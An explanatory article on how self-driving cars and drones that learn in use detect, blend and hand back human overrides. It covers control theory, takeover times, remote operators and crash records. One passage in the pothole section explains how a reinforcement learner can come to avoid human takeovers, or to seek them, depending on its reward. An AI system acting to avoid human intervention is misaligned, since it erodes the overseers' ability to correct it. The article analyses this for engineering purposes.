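# Human override of self-driving cars and drones that learn in use

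## Background: how cars and drones learn, and who can override them

Self-driving cars and autonomous drones use software to do some or all of the steering, braking or flying. Some of this software changes with experience. A drone may re-estimate in flight how much throttle it needs to hover, and a carmaker may retrain a driving model on recordings from its customers' cars. A driver can still turn the wheel, or a pilot move the sticks, and the vehicle follows the person's command instead of the program's. Any human input that replaces or alters the system's command is an *override*. If the person assumes full control, the override is a *takeover*, and the return of control to the system is the *handback*. When a vehicle learns from its own trips, the data it learns from includes overrides, and careless use of that data can make it drive or fly worse.

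### The control loop

A self-driving car or drone repeats four steps many times a second: sense, plan, command, actuate. The loop is simplest in drones. PX4, an open-source autopilot, divides most of the work among three components. An estimator combines sensor readings into a vehicle state, such as the drone's tilt. A controller compares that state with a setpoint, or target value, and outputs a correction. The position controller, for example, takes a desired position and outputs the tilt and thrust that will move the drone there. A mixer then translates a command such as "turn right" into a separate command for each motor, within the motors' limits. The sensors register the resulting movement, and the loop starts again. Most of PX4's motion-sensor drivers sample data 1,000 times a second and publish it 250 times a second, while the navigation software runs far more slowly.

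In a car, planning is a much larger part of the loop. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model that runs on production vehicles in three Chinese cities. The model uses seven camera views and the point cloud from a lidar (a laser range scanner) to build an overhead map of the surroundings, then proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds. Another part of the network ranks the paths, and the top one goes to the vehicle's controls. The model replans ten times a second, so the car follows only the start of each path before a new one replaces it.

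More than one part of this loop can learn. The controller relies on numbers that describe the vehicle, such as how sharply it turns for a given steering torque, and software can estimate those numbers while the vehicle moves. The planner may be a neural network, and engineers or an onboard algorithm can change its weights. Such updates are useful because tyres and motors wear, batteries run down and wind changes, so a description of the vehicle that was accurate at the factory becomes outdated.

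### Policies, rewards and adaptation

A *policy* is the rule that maps what the system senses to what it does. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) describes a research drone that Ren, Zhu and colleagues built at the University of Zurich. The drone's policy is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The network takes in the drone's state, the path the drone should follow and its recent commands, and outputs four numbers, one for thrust and three for rates of rotation.

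A *reward* is a number that scores what happened. Brouet (2017), in *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, gives the example of a warehouse-style robot that earns one point for stacking boxes correctly and another for fetching a box from outside. *Reinforcement learning* changes the policy, by trial and error, so as to raise the total reward over time. The usual total is

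J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If trips outside bring the robot more points than staying in, its policy shifts towards going outside.

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce what people did, using recordings instead of rewards. Tesla's *Article 39*, which lists how the company's driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (FSD) departs from a regulation, describes the core of FSD as a neural network that learns to imitate safe human driving. A developer can combine imitation learning with reinforcement learning. According to the release notes in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), training on hard reinforcement learning examples from the fleet improved how FSD handles traffic lights.

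*Adaptive control* is an older and more limited method. An adaptive controller estimates properties of the vehicle as it runs and adjusts its own commands to match. ArduPilot's *Setting Hover Throttle* describes an example from another open-source drone autopilot. The software stores a number h, usually between 0.2 and 0.6, for the throttle that holds the drone in a hover. Whenever the drone hovers steadily, the software moves h slowly towards the average motor output u. In the simplest form of such a rule, each step sets h to h + a(u − h), where a is a small fraction. If someone hangs a camera under the drone, u might rise from 0.35 to 0.42. h then follows it, which gives the autopilot a better starting guess but changes nothing else about how the drone flies.

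### Three speeds of learning

The hover rule adjusts a handful of numbers on the vehicle over seconds to minutes. This kind of *parameter adaptation* is in ordinary use. ArduPilot's learner runs in all flight modes except the manual ones, Stabilize and Acro, and users can switch it off. For cars, openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that owners add to existing vehicles. It began learning each car's steering response live, and saving the result after every drive, with *openpilot 0.9.0*.

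In policy learning on the vehicle, the weights of the network that flies or drives change within minutes or hours, from the vehicle's own experience. Ren, Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this with a drone. They first train a cautious policy on a simple physics model of the drone, which takes seconds. When the drone flies, a second network learns the difference between the physics model's predictions and what the drone actually did. Starting from the drone's latest real state, the software uses the corrected model to simulate short stretches of flight and adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the reward. It also speeds up the reference path as the drone gets better at following it, subject to safety constraints. In about 100 seconds of flight, the peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second, and after two minutes of training the drone completed an inspection course in strong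 wind in 42% less time.

Those figures come from a research quadrotor that learned with no human intervention, so they don't show how a pilot taking control would have affected the learning. Ren, Zhu and colleagues write that learned quadrotor controllers are typically trained offline and stay fixed in use. PX4 fits that description. PX4's *Neural Network Control* describes two modules for flying with a neural network and labels both experimental. One of them, which PX4's *RAPTOR* lists for an upcoming version, is a policy trained in advance that can fly many different quadrotors without retuning. It adapts to the aircraft without further training.

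The large car fleets use *offline retraining*. Vehicles record their trips, and the developer updates the model on its own computers, tests it, and releases it as a new fixed version. Waymo, which runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, gives the fullest public account. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a separate model, called the Critic, flags poor driving in the logs, and the developers generate better alternatives as training data. They test the retrained model in simulation and put it on the road only once the company's safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo also uses reinforcement learning, but inside the simulator. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same cycle. Waymo does not state outright that the model on the car never changes between releases, but the procedure strongly suggests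 it. Ren, Zeng and colleagues also retrain their production model offline, using logs of takeovers.

Updating a driving model this way is slow largely because developers have to collect enough rare events and test the result. Computing adds less delay; training openpilot's driving model from scratch took 36 hours at the 0.9.0 release, down from around a week. Collection and testing also give people a chance to look at the data before it changes any vehicle's behaviour. A controller that adapts in seconds leaves no time for this, so its rules for handling an override have to be in place beforehand.

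Tesla has announced a feature that may not fit these categories. In July 2026 Elon Musk wrote that its cars would gradually remember what their owners do and adjust to each owner's preferences. 赵 (2026) pointed out in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！* that Tesla had not said whether the learning would run in the car or in the cloud. By October, according to IT之家's *特斯拉FSD将迎重要升级* (2026), Tesla planned to use an owner's manual lane choices and light touches of the wheel as training feedback, and to copy parking habits. 智能车参考's *特斯拉FSD新能力曝光* interprets the feature as a layer of personal preferences over a base model that can already drive. This design seems likelier, but the interpretation is an outsider's, based on two short posts. If the preferences update in the car, Tesla will have brought a limited form of *online learning* (changing a controller's parameters or policy on the vehicle, from data gathered in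 use) to a mass-market driving system. As of late 2026, full policy learning on the vehicle seems to be at the research stage.

### Who can override

The driver of a car with driver assistance can override it most directly, using the wheel and pedals. Both FSD and openpilot require the driver to supervise and be ready to take over. Tesla now also invites drivers to select a reason on the screen after they intervene, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11*. A *safety driver* has the same controls, but works in a test vehicle and is there to intervene when the system errs. The distinction matters for learning because an owner may take over out of taste or impatience, while a safety driver follows instructions. Developers' test reports count *disengagements*, the times automated driving switched off, but a count alone does not separate these motives.

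A drone pilot overrides the autopilot with a transmitter. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* lists manual modes, in which the pilot steers with the sticks and gets varying amounts of help, and autonomous modes, such as flying a stored mission or returning home. The pilot changes mode with a switch or from a ground station. According to PX4, moving the sticks also switches a multicopter from autonomous flight to the manual Position mode by default, unless the autopilot is dealing with a critically low battery.

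ArduPilot's software for fixed-wing aircraft instead defaults to "stick mixing" during automatic missions, which ArduPilot's *auto mode* documentation describes as letting the pilot steer in a way that can override the autopilot. The mission continues and the aircraft stays in automatic mode, so the pilot can override the autopilot without taking over. This case is harder for a learning system, because a log that recorded only the flight mode would not show the pilot's input.

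A *remote operator* sits outside the vehicle and either advises it or drives it over a data link. The role is most relevant to robotaxis, which carry no driver. Private fleets in China and the United States reached about 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by AFP. The link delays commands. According to ArduPilot's *RC Input (aka Pilot Input)*, stick commands sent over telemetry typically produce a laggy response. At 15 metres per second, a half-second delay means a correction takes effect 7.5 metres past the point the operator intended.

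A *safety filter* is a separate component that does a similar job automatically. It checks each command and replaces any that would take the vehicle outside a set of safe states. Waymo's cars have such a layer on board, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. A filter's correction is not an override in the sense used here, since no person is involved, but it creates the same difficulty for learning because the vehicle did something other than what the policy commanded.

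### A pothole and three problems

Suppose a car is keeping its lane, and its software has not detected a pothole ahead. The driver steers left around the hole, then lets go, and the car returns to the middle of the lane. This happens fairly often. Tesla's notes for FSD 14.3 in April 2026 listed pothole avoidance among "upcoming improvements", and *Проблемы с ямами и навигацией* (2026) found it still missing from the main release notes about six months later. One tester filmed an earlier version steering so that a hole passed between the wheels, but IT之家 noted that nobody could confirm the network had recognised a pothole, and the behaviour has been inconsistent since.

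The swerve corrupts the data. Suppose the car learns its steering response from the rule that sideways acceleration equals k times steering torque, and the true k is 2. The driver applies 0.30 units of torque to the left while the lane keeper applies 0.05 to the right to hold the centre. The net 0.25 produces an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared to the left. A learner that records only the lane keeper's torque pairs 0.05 to the right with 0.5 to the left and estimates k as −10, which would mean that steering right turns the car left. One such point among thousands does little harm, but an estimator that relies on the last few seconds has far fewer points to dilute it. The obvious remedy is *gating*, pausing learning or discarding data while a stated condition holds, such as a hand on the wheel. ArduPilot's hover rule already does this coarsely by ignoring the manual modes.

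A takeover also changes what the learner is rewarded for. If a reinforcement learner earns one point for every tenth of a second in its lane, with γ at 0.99, uninterrupted driving is worth 100 points. If a takeover after five seconds ends the count, the same approach to the pothole is worth only 39.5, so the learner has a reason to avoid that road, or any situation in which drivers tend to grab the wheel. Similarly, Brouet's robot learns to stay indoors and stack boxes because an operator stops it from going out in the rain. But the effect depends on the reward and on how the algorithm treats the interrupted steps, so Rachid Guerraoui, one of the researchers Brouet interviewed, overstates the case when he says that AI "will always seek to avoid human intervention". If the reward consists only of penalties, a takeover that ends the count also ends the penalties, which gives the learner a reason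 to seek takeovers. If the count continues while the driver steers, the learner gets credit for the driver's swerve.

The car may also learn the wrong thing from the swerve. The driver may have reacted late, in which case a model trained to copy the recording learns to swerve late. Or the dark patch may have been fresh tar, and the car's original path was fine. Ren, Zeng and colleagues find both problems in real takeover logs, where direct imitation can reinforce delayed responses or discourage appropriate manoeuvres. Even if the swerve was well timed, the car's sensors may not have registered the hole, and training may then link the swerve to something they did register, such as a parked van. A car that stored the swerve as its owner's preference for that spot might also keep swerving after a road crew had filled the hole. Discarding the whole episode would keep these errors out, but the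 swerve may be the only sign in the log that there was a hole.

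## Detecting an override and passing control back and forth

A vehicle that learns in use can handle an override properly only if its log records when a person was steering. This is hard to detect because the steering wheel can also turn when nobody means to steer, and a driver who means to may push very lightly.

### Sensing the person's input

In a car, the main evidence of an override comes from a torque sensor in the steering column. Rough roads and resting hands both disturb its reading. A hand that hangs from the rim with a weight of 5 newtons, 0.19 metres from the centre, adds almost 1 newton metre (N·m).

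Suppose the measured steering torque fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.4 N·m on a rough road when nobody is touching the wheel. If the software declares an override whenever the torque exceeds 1.2 N·m (three standard deviations) in either direction, about 0.27% of samples will trigger one by chance. At 100 samples a second, this makes about 16 false overrides a minute, assuming the samples are independent. A threshold of 2.4 N·m would remove nearly all of them, but it would also miss a driver who nudges the car away from a lorry with 1.5 N·m.

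The usual compromise is to require the torque to last for a minimum time. If it has to stay above 1.2 N·m for 0.2 seconds, the software ignores isolated spikes, but a car at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres before the software registers the override. UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, requires a threshold that combines force and duration. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, caps the force a driver needs to override lane keeping at 50 newtons, or 9.5 N·m on the same wheel, so carmakers can choose from a wide range of thresholds.

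Control and learning probably need different thresholds for detecting an override. A false detection is dangerous for control because the lane keeper may stop steering when nobody has taken over. For learning, a false detection only means discarding some data, but a missed override can distort the steering estimate, as in the pothole example. The threshold for pausing parameter learning should therefore probably be lower than the one for giving up the steering.

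Overrides are easier to detect on drones, since a transmitter's sticks return to the centre and the wind doesn't move them. By default, PX4 requires the pilot to move a stick by 30% of its range to take control from an automatic flight. A mode switch is a clearer signal, but it records only when the pilot flipped it, which may be some time after the pilot decided to step in. The time stamp on a remote operator's command shows when the operator sent it, not when the vehicle acted on it.

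The end of an override is also hard to detect. A driver holding the wheel still through a long bend may apply almost no torque, so a low reading doesn't prove that the driver has let go. Designers therefore often set a lower torque threshold for ending an override than for detecting one, and add a delay.

### Who has authority next

A driver can fully take over one part of the driving without taking over the rest. When the driver of an openpilot car turns the wheel, the software gives up the steering but stays engaged, while pressing the brake switches it off. A log that records only whether the software is on or off would not show the steering override, just as it would not show stick mixing in ArduPilot.

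Blended control sends a mixture of the two commands to the actuators. In a simple version,

u = αu_h + (1 − α)u_s

where u_h is the human's command, u_s is the system's and α, between 0 and 1, is the human's share. If the driver commands 0.30 to the left, the system commands 0.05 to the right and α is 0.6, the car gets 0.16 to the left. A learner can make sense of the resulting motion only if the log holds both commands and α at every step. Another way to blend is through force. The system turns the wheel with a motor, and the driver can overpower it by pushing harder. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, describe an experimental version that adjusts the strength of the guidance to how tightly the person grips the control.

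With advice-only assistance, the person supplies information or a suggestion, and the system issues every command. The record of commands stays complete, but the person's influence is harder to trace because the log must also include what they suggested and whether the system followed it.

Eraslan and colleagues tested a takeover design and a supervisory design with people at a desktop flight simulator. Both designs rely on what they call *capacity for manoeuvre*, the reserve an actuator has left before it reaches its limit. For a command u and a limit u_max, the reserve at any moment is

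c = 1 − |u|/u_max

so an elevator at 80% of its travel has 0.2 left. In the takeover experiment, a simple autopilot flew until the aircraft's dynamics suddenly changed. A sound then told the subject to take over with a joystick and keep the aircraft's nose on a moving target. The researchers compared an immediate alert, a late alert and an alert based on the reserve. The last of these sounded when the reserve's rate of change, after smoothing, departed from its normal average by more than three standard deviations.

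Fifteen people flew the harsher failure, in which the reserve-based alert came after 1.1 seconds and the late one after 5.5. The tracking error averaged 478 with the autopilot alone, 383 with the late alert, 354 with the immediate alert and 348 with the reserve-based alert. With standard errors of about 15, the difference between the last two is too small to rank them. The researchers measured smoothness by how much the error grew from the ten seconds before the failure to the ten seconds after it. The reserve-based alert scored 26, the immediate alert 82 and the late alert 216, with lower scores being better. Eraslan and colleagues conclude that pilots should not take over too late, and that an instant takeover may be unnecessary.

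Eraslan and colleagues' smoothness score is weaker evidence than the tracking error. It covers the ten seconds after the failure, so it includes time when the struggling autopilot was still flying. In the test with a milder failure and three subjects, the late group took control 11.06 seconds after the failure on average. This was after the scoring window had closed, so the group's score of 196 describes the autopilot alone, yet it was slightly better than the other two groups' scores of 203 and 209. The experiment also doesn't show that pilots can monitor the reserve for themselves, because the subjects were given the alert.

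In the supervisory experiment, an adaptive autopilot flew a simulated F-16 throughout, and the person only chose a number μ from 1 to 20. A higher μ kept the control surfaces further from their limits, at some cost in following the flight path. The elevator's limit was 3 units, and the correction began above 2.25. If the autopilot wanted a command v above 2.25, the software sent

u = (v + 2.25μ)/(1 + μ)

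to the actuator. For v = 4, a μ of 1 gives 3.13, which still hits the limit, while a μ of 9 gives 2.43 and leaves about a fifth of the travel in reserve.

Ten people set μ while two failures in a row cut the actuators to 20% and then 15% of their normal effect. The normalised reserve averaged 1.16 with their settings, against 0.92 for an adaptive autopilot alone and 0.81 for one with μ fixed at 50. It rose to 1.21 when the autopilot also received an estimate of the damage, but software supplied that estimate, so this part of the gain is weak evidence about human judgement. The fixed value of 50 was also far outside the range the subjects could use, and their training had taught them good settings. An autopilot with a better fixed μ might have matched them.

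The researchers did not test the two designs against each other. The supervisory design is attractive for a learning system because the human contributes a single logged number and the autopilot issues every command. However, it works only if the autopilot can still fly the aircraft.

### How quickly people respond

Subjects in the takeover experiment reacted to the alarm in about one second. They had practised, knew it was coming and had nothing else to do, so one second is close to a best case.

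Drivers are slower and vary far more. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent and when they could hear or feel the alert, and later when they were holding a phone or other device. Takeover times also varied more between drivers in experiments with slower averages.

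In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when they were ready, without urgency. The median response took 4.56 seconds and the slowest took 25.75. When the drivers had been reading, the median rose to 6.06 seconds. UN Regulation No. 157 gives the driver at least ten seconds after a request before the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, which would be enough for the typical driver in this study but not for the slowest. After requesting a takeover, a system therefore has to keep driving, and keep recording that it is driving, until the person's input arrives.

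All these drivers responded to a request. A supervisor who has to notice an error without help has a harder task. The best-documented failure of this kind is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car with one operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to prevent false alarms. The operator's alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

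The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about complacency, the loss of attention that develops when automation usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one several months earlier.

If the system had alerted the operator at first detection and she had responded in the average 2.72 seconds, she would have had 2.9 seconds left to brake, about as long as a car at 43 mph needs for an emergency stop. But if a car sounded an alert for every object it couldn't classify, its operator would soon start to ignore the sound. Uber in effect relied on the operator to catch hazards its system missed, while the system gave her almost no help in spotting them.

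Supervision also gets harder if the vehicle's behaviour has changed since the supervisor last saw it, because people judge whether to step in partly by what the vehicle normally does. Suppose a car approaches red lights at 15 metres per second and has always begun to brake 60 metres away. If it fails to brake, an attentive driver can notice at that point. An emergency stop at 6 metres per second squared takes 18.75 metres, so the driver has 2.75 seconds to respond. If learning then shifts the normal braking point to 45 metres, the new behaviour is safe in itself, but a driver who has come to expect it will have only 1.75 seconds to respond to a failure, and one who still expects braking at 60 metres will take over when nothing is wrong.

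There is little direct evidence on this. Eraslan and colleagues told their subjects during training that the settings that worked for single failures stopped working when two failures combined, so a supervisor's experience with one version of an aircraft was a poor guide to the next. Displays can help by showing what a vehicle is about to do, but not always. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, some people who complained about Tesla's FSD at red lights alleged that it gave no warning of its intended behaviour as it approached. These complaints don't concern a change in behaviour, but a driver who gets no such warning has only past experience to go on.

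With offline retraining, the driver at least gets a release date and notes to read. With online learning, the vehicle's behaviour may shift a little on every trip, but never enough on a single trip to give the driver a reason to look more closely. A developer could limit how much behaviour can change between notices, or tell the driver when a quantity such as braking distance has changed by more than a set amount.

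### Handing control back

When the person lets go, the system's first command depends on what its controller was calculating in the meantime. Many lane keepers use a command of the form

u = K_p e + I

where e is the car's distance from its target line, K_p is a fixed gain, and I is the integral term, which grows at a rate of K_i e. The integral term exists to remove steady errors. If a crosswind holds the car slightly off its line, I builds up until the steering cancels the wind.

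During an override, the same mechanism builds up a correction that nobody wants. Suppose the driver holds the car 0.5 metres left of its line for 8 seconds to give a row of cyclists more room. With an integral gain of 0.1 per second, the stored steering command is

0.1 × 0.5 × 8 = 0.4

on a scale where 1 is the most the system may apply. This is *integrator windup*. If K_p is 0.2, the proportional term adds another 0.1. On a straight road the driver was steering at roughly zero, so at the moment of release the command jumps from 0 to 0.5 towards the right, where the cyclists are. The car then overshoots, because the stored 0.4 drains away only while the car is on the other side of its line. That would take, for example, 1 metre of error to the right for 4 seconds.

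Freezing the integral term during the override prevents most of this. The term stays at zero, so the jump at release is only 0.1. One of openpilot's steering controllers freezes its integral term while the driver presses on the wheel.

A more general remedy, *back-calculation*, feeds the difference between the actual command and the controller's own command back into the integral term:

dI/dt = K_i e + (u_actual − u)/T

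With T at 1 second and the numbers above, I settles at −0.05 and the controller's command at 0.05, close to what the driver is doing. This method needs a measurement of the command that reached the wheels, which a learner also needs to explain the car's motion.

*Bumpless transfer* removes the jump. At handback, the software sets I so that the system's command equals the driver's last one. Here I = 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the total starts at zero. As the integral term grows by 0.05 a second, the car begins to drift back to its line. But this rule can be unsafe if the driver lets go in the middle of a sharp swerve. With the steering at 0.3, it sets I to 0.2 and continues the swerve. A designer can avoid this by delaying handback until the steering is steady, or by moving the target line to the car's present position and sliding it back over a few seconds.

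These remedies leave open when control should return to the software. Automatic return is convenient after a brief nudge, but after a full takeover, an explicit action such as a button press is safer because it makes clear whether the person or the software is driving.

### Operators outside the vehicle

Robotaxi companies disagree about how much authority a remote operator should have. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies about their remote staff, and his office summarised the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. At most of the companies, operators only give advice, but Tesla's may also take control and drive at up to 10 mph. In a letter quoted by Futurism, Tesla's Karen Steakley described this as "the final escalation maneuver", for use after every other option had failed.

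Waymo told Markey that it had never used remote driving. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, but they have done so only in training. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per agent, too many to watch continuously, so Waymo has to rely on each car to detect when it needs help.

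Delay is one reason not to give remote operators direct control. Waymo (2026) puts its median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 for those abroad. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from car to operator and 80 back, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 one way. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. With Motional's delays, a car moving at Tesla's 10 mph limit would travel 1.7 metres during the signal's round trip, and another 4.5 metres if the operator took a second to react. A Waymo moving at 2 mph would travel about 1.2 metres in the same total time.

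The known crashes under remote control all involve Tesla. The first two happened in Austin, with a safety monitor aboard and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025, a robotaxi failed to move off and the monitor asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator, who had taken over to help with navigation, drove into a construction barrier at 9 mph. Both speeds were within Tesla's limit. Tesla withheld its crash narratives from the public until May, so nobody outside the company could tell that a person had been driving (Electrek, 2026).

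Three more crashes have come to light since. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* lists one into a tree stump in Houston in May 2026 and two in August at about 1 mph or less, into a parked SUV in Dallas and a dumpster in Austin. These were minor collisions, and they can't be used to calculate a crash rate because none of the seven companies disclosed how often its operators step in. The operators also take over in difficult situations. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) points out that in four of the five crashes, the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed by itself. Motorhead, a persistent critic of Tesla, also found no remote driver in any of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. That would be expected if those companies don't drive remotely, and it doesn't show that Tesla's operators are careless.

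How Tesla recorded the crashes matters more for learning. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five, and in two of them left the remote operator out of the field for who was driving. The label may follow from how regulators count crashes. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), an NHTSA analysis, includes any crash in which the automated system was engaged at some point in the previous 30 seconds. That is reasonable for crash statistics, since it stops a company from excluding a crash because someone grabbed the wheel at the last moment. But a training log that used the same label would attribute the remote operator's crash into the fence to the car's own policy.

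Advice can also cause errors. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance, but any car that asks for help because it is uncertain about the scene has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

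### When the link fails

A remote operator can't override a vehicle once the data link drops, so the vehicle needs a fallback that works without the link. Several robotaxi companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off the road, if they can't contact an operator in time. Markey's office objects that this assumes a car can pull over safely without guidance, when it may have asked for guidance because it was stuck.

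A drone can't pull over, and its battery limits how long it can wait. By default, PX4 treats half a second without stick data as a lost control link. A multicopter then hovers for five seconds to give the pilot time to restore the connection before it flies home. Multicopters running ArduPilot also return home by default. When the radio link recovers, ArduPilot stays in the fallback mode until the pilot moves the mode switch. This prevents a sudden handback to a pilot whose sticks may be in any position, but a pilot who doesn't know the rule may push the sticks and think the radio is still dead.

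A lost radio link can also look like an override in the data. Some receivers continue to output the last stick positions after they lose the transmitter. If the pilot was holding the stick to the left when the link dropped, the autopilot keeps receiving a left command that no one is giving. It may then fail to start its fallback, and a learner may record the drift as the pilot's choice. ArduPilot's instructions tell users to set the receiver to send no signal, or an abnormally low throttle value, when it loses contact, so that the autopilot can distinguish a lost link from a pilot holding the stick still.

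## Keeping the human's input out of the controller's estimates

After detecting an override, an adaptive controller still needs a rule for handling the data from it. The controller learns how the vehicle responds by comparing its own commands with the motion that follows, and during an override a person causes some of that motion. The pothole swerve produced one outlier. A light, steady push on the wheel can do more harm, because in the data it looks like a lasting change in the car.

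### How a model reference controller learns

In *model reference adaptive control*, the designer specifies how the vehicle should respond to a request, and the controller adjusts itself until the vehicle responds that way. NASA has flown a version of this controller on a modified F-15, according to Nguyen's *Hybrid Adaptive Flight Control with Model Inversion Adaptation*. A car's steering can illustrate how it works.

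The *plant* is the vehicle under control. If y is the car's sideways acceleration and u the steering command, a simple plant is

dy/dt = −ay + bu

For a constant command, y settles at (b/a)u. With a = 2 and b = 4, the car's acceleration settles at twice the command, as in the pothole example. Suppose the designer knows a but not b.

The *reference model* is the response the designer wants to a requested acceleration r:

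dy_m/dt = −ay_m + ar

The reference model's output y_m settles at r. The controller commands u = θr and can adjust θ. The correct value, which makes the car match the reference model, is θ* = a/b = 0.5.

The *tracking error* is e = y − y_m. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

de/dt = −ae + b(θ − θ*)r

The *update law* changes θ to reduce this error:

dθ/dt = −γer

where the positive number γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the car turns left more sharply than the reference model, e and r are both positive and θ falls.

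To show that this rule is stable, combine the tracking error and the parameter error into one quantity:

V = e²/2 + (b/2γ)(θ − θ*)²

Substituting the update law into the rate of change of V cancels the terms containing θ − θ* and leaves dV/dt = −ae². V therefore never grows, so both errors stay bounded. But θ reaches the correct value only if the requests vary enough, a condition Nguyen calls *persistent excitation*. On a straight road r is zero, so θ doesn't change even if it is wrong.

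Now let the driver add a steering input h. The plant receives u + h, and the equations become

de/dt = −ae + b(θ − θ*)r + bh

dV/dt = −ae² + beh

The last term can make V grow, so the guarantee no longer holds. The update law does not include h, so it corrects θ for all of the tracking error, which is right only if the controller's own command caused all of the motion.

### A light push in a long bend

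Suppose a lane keeper with the correct θ of 0.5 requests 1.0 metre per second squared in a long bend. The driver wants a tighter line and adds a steady 0.2 to the command. The car's acceleration starts to rise towards 1.4 while the reference model stays at 1.0, so the update law lowers θ until the total command is back at 0.5, with 0.3 from the system and 0.2 from the driver. With γ at 0.25, θ falls to 0.32 within four seconds.

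The controller now needs a command of only 0.3 for an acceleration of 1.0. This implies a gain of 3.33, although the true gain is still 2. The driver lets go, and the next bend requires an acceleration of 0.6. The system commands 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which produces only 0.36, 40% too little. If nothing else corrected the steering, the car would be about half a metre wide of its line after two seconds. A real lane keeper also reacts to its position in the lane, which would hide part of the error.

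In this gentler bend, the error in θ shrinks with a time constant of about five seconds, compared with one second in the bend where it arose. A driver who resists the steering by 0.2 causes the opposite error. θ climbs to 0.7, and the car then turns 40% too sharply.

Some human input does not cause this problem. In Nguyen's aircraft design, the pilot's stick and pedals feed the reference model, so the pilot changes r, but the controller still issues every command to the control surfaces. The motion therefore still has a single, known cause. The problem arises when a person's input reaches the actuators by another route, such as a car's steering column.

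### Gating

The simplest remedy is to hold θ fixed while the driver is steering. This requires no model of the driver, only a measurement of whether the driver is steering.

If the controller learns slowly, the gate can close a little late without much harm. In the example, a detection delay of 0.2 seconds lowers θ from 0.5 to about 0.497. A delay of a full second lowers it to 0.447, and the next bend comes out 11% short. A controller that adapts ten times faster needs a correspondingly faster gate.

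Reopening the gate also requires care, because the reference model has usually kept running during the override and its output no longer matches the car's motion when the driver lets go. The update law will act on this tracking error, even though the driver caused it. The designer can reset the reference model to the car's actual motion at that moment, or wait for the error to fade before reopening the gate. When a is 2, about 2% of the error remains after two seconds.

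The main cost of gating is the discarded data, which matters most when overrides cluster in particular conditions.

### Measuring what the person did

A controller that has access to h can include it in its estimates. In the example, a learner that fits y = k(u + h) divides 1.0 by 0.5 to get the correct gain of 2, and it can keep learning throughout the override.

The driver's input is difficult to put on the same scale as the lane keeper's command. A steering-column sensor measures the driver's torque in newton metres, while the command is a fraction of what the lane keeper's motor may apply, and power steering changes how much effect each has. If a conversion error makes the software record the driver's 0.2 as 0.15, the estimated gain is 1.0/0.45 = 2.22, and the lane keeper steers 10% too little on the next bend. This is still much better than ignoring the driver, but gating would have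 discarded the affected data.

Another way is to measure at a point where the two inputs have already merged. openpilot runs a separate learner for the car's steering geometry, which it estimates from the angle of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how fast the car is rotating. *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd* contains no test for driver steering, because a given wheel angle turns the car by the same amount whoever is holding the wheel. The learner uses data only above a minimum speed and with the wheel turned less than 45 degrees. It can't replace a learner based on torque, however, because it doesn't show how hard the motor must push to reach a given angle.

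### Bounding the parameters

Bounding the gain estimate limits the damage from any bad data. Suppose the software keeps the estimate within 30% of a factory value of 2 (1.4 to 2.6). It then reduces the false estimate of 3.33 to 2.6. In the next bend, the system commands 0.6/2.6 = 0.23 and gets 0.46, which is 23% short of the required 0.6 instead of 40%.

The same bound prevents the controller from learning correct values outside it. If a modification to the steering really had raised the gain to 3.33, the controller's estimate would stay at 2.6 and the car would turn 28% too sharply. The bound also doesn't prevent bias within it, so a driver who regularly helps a little can still shift the estimate by up to 30%.

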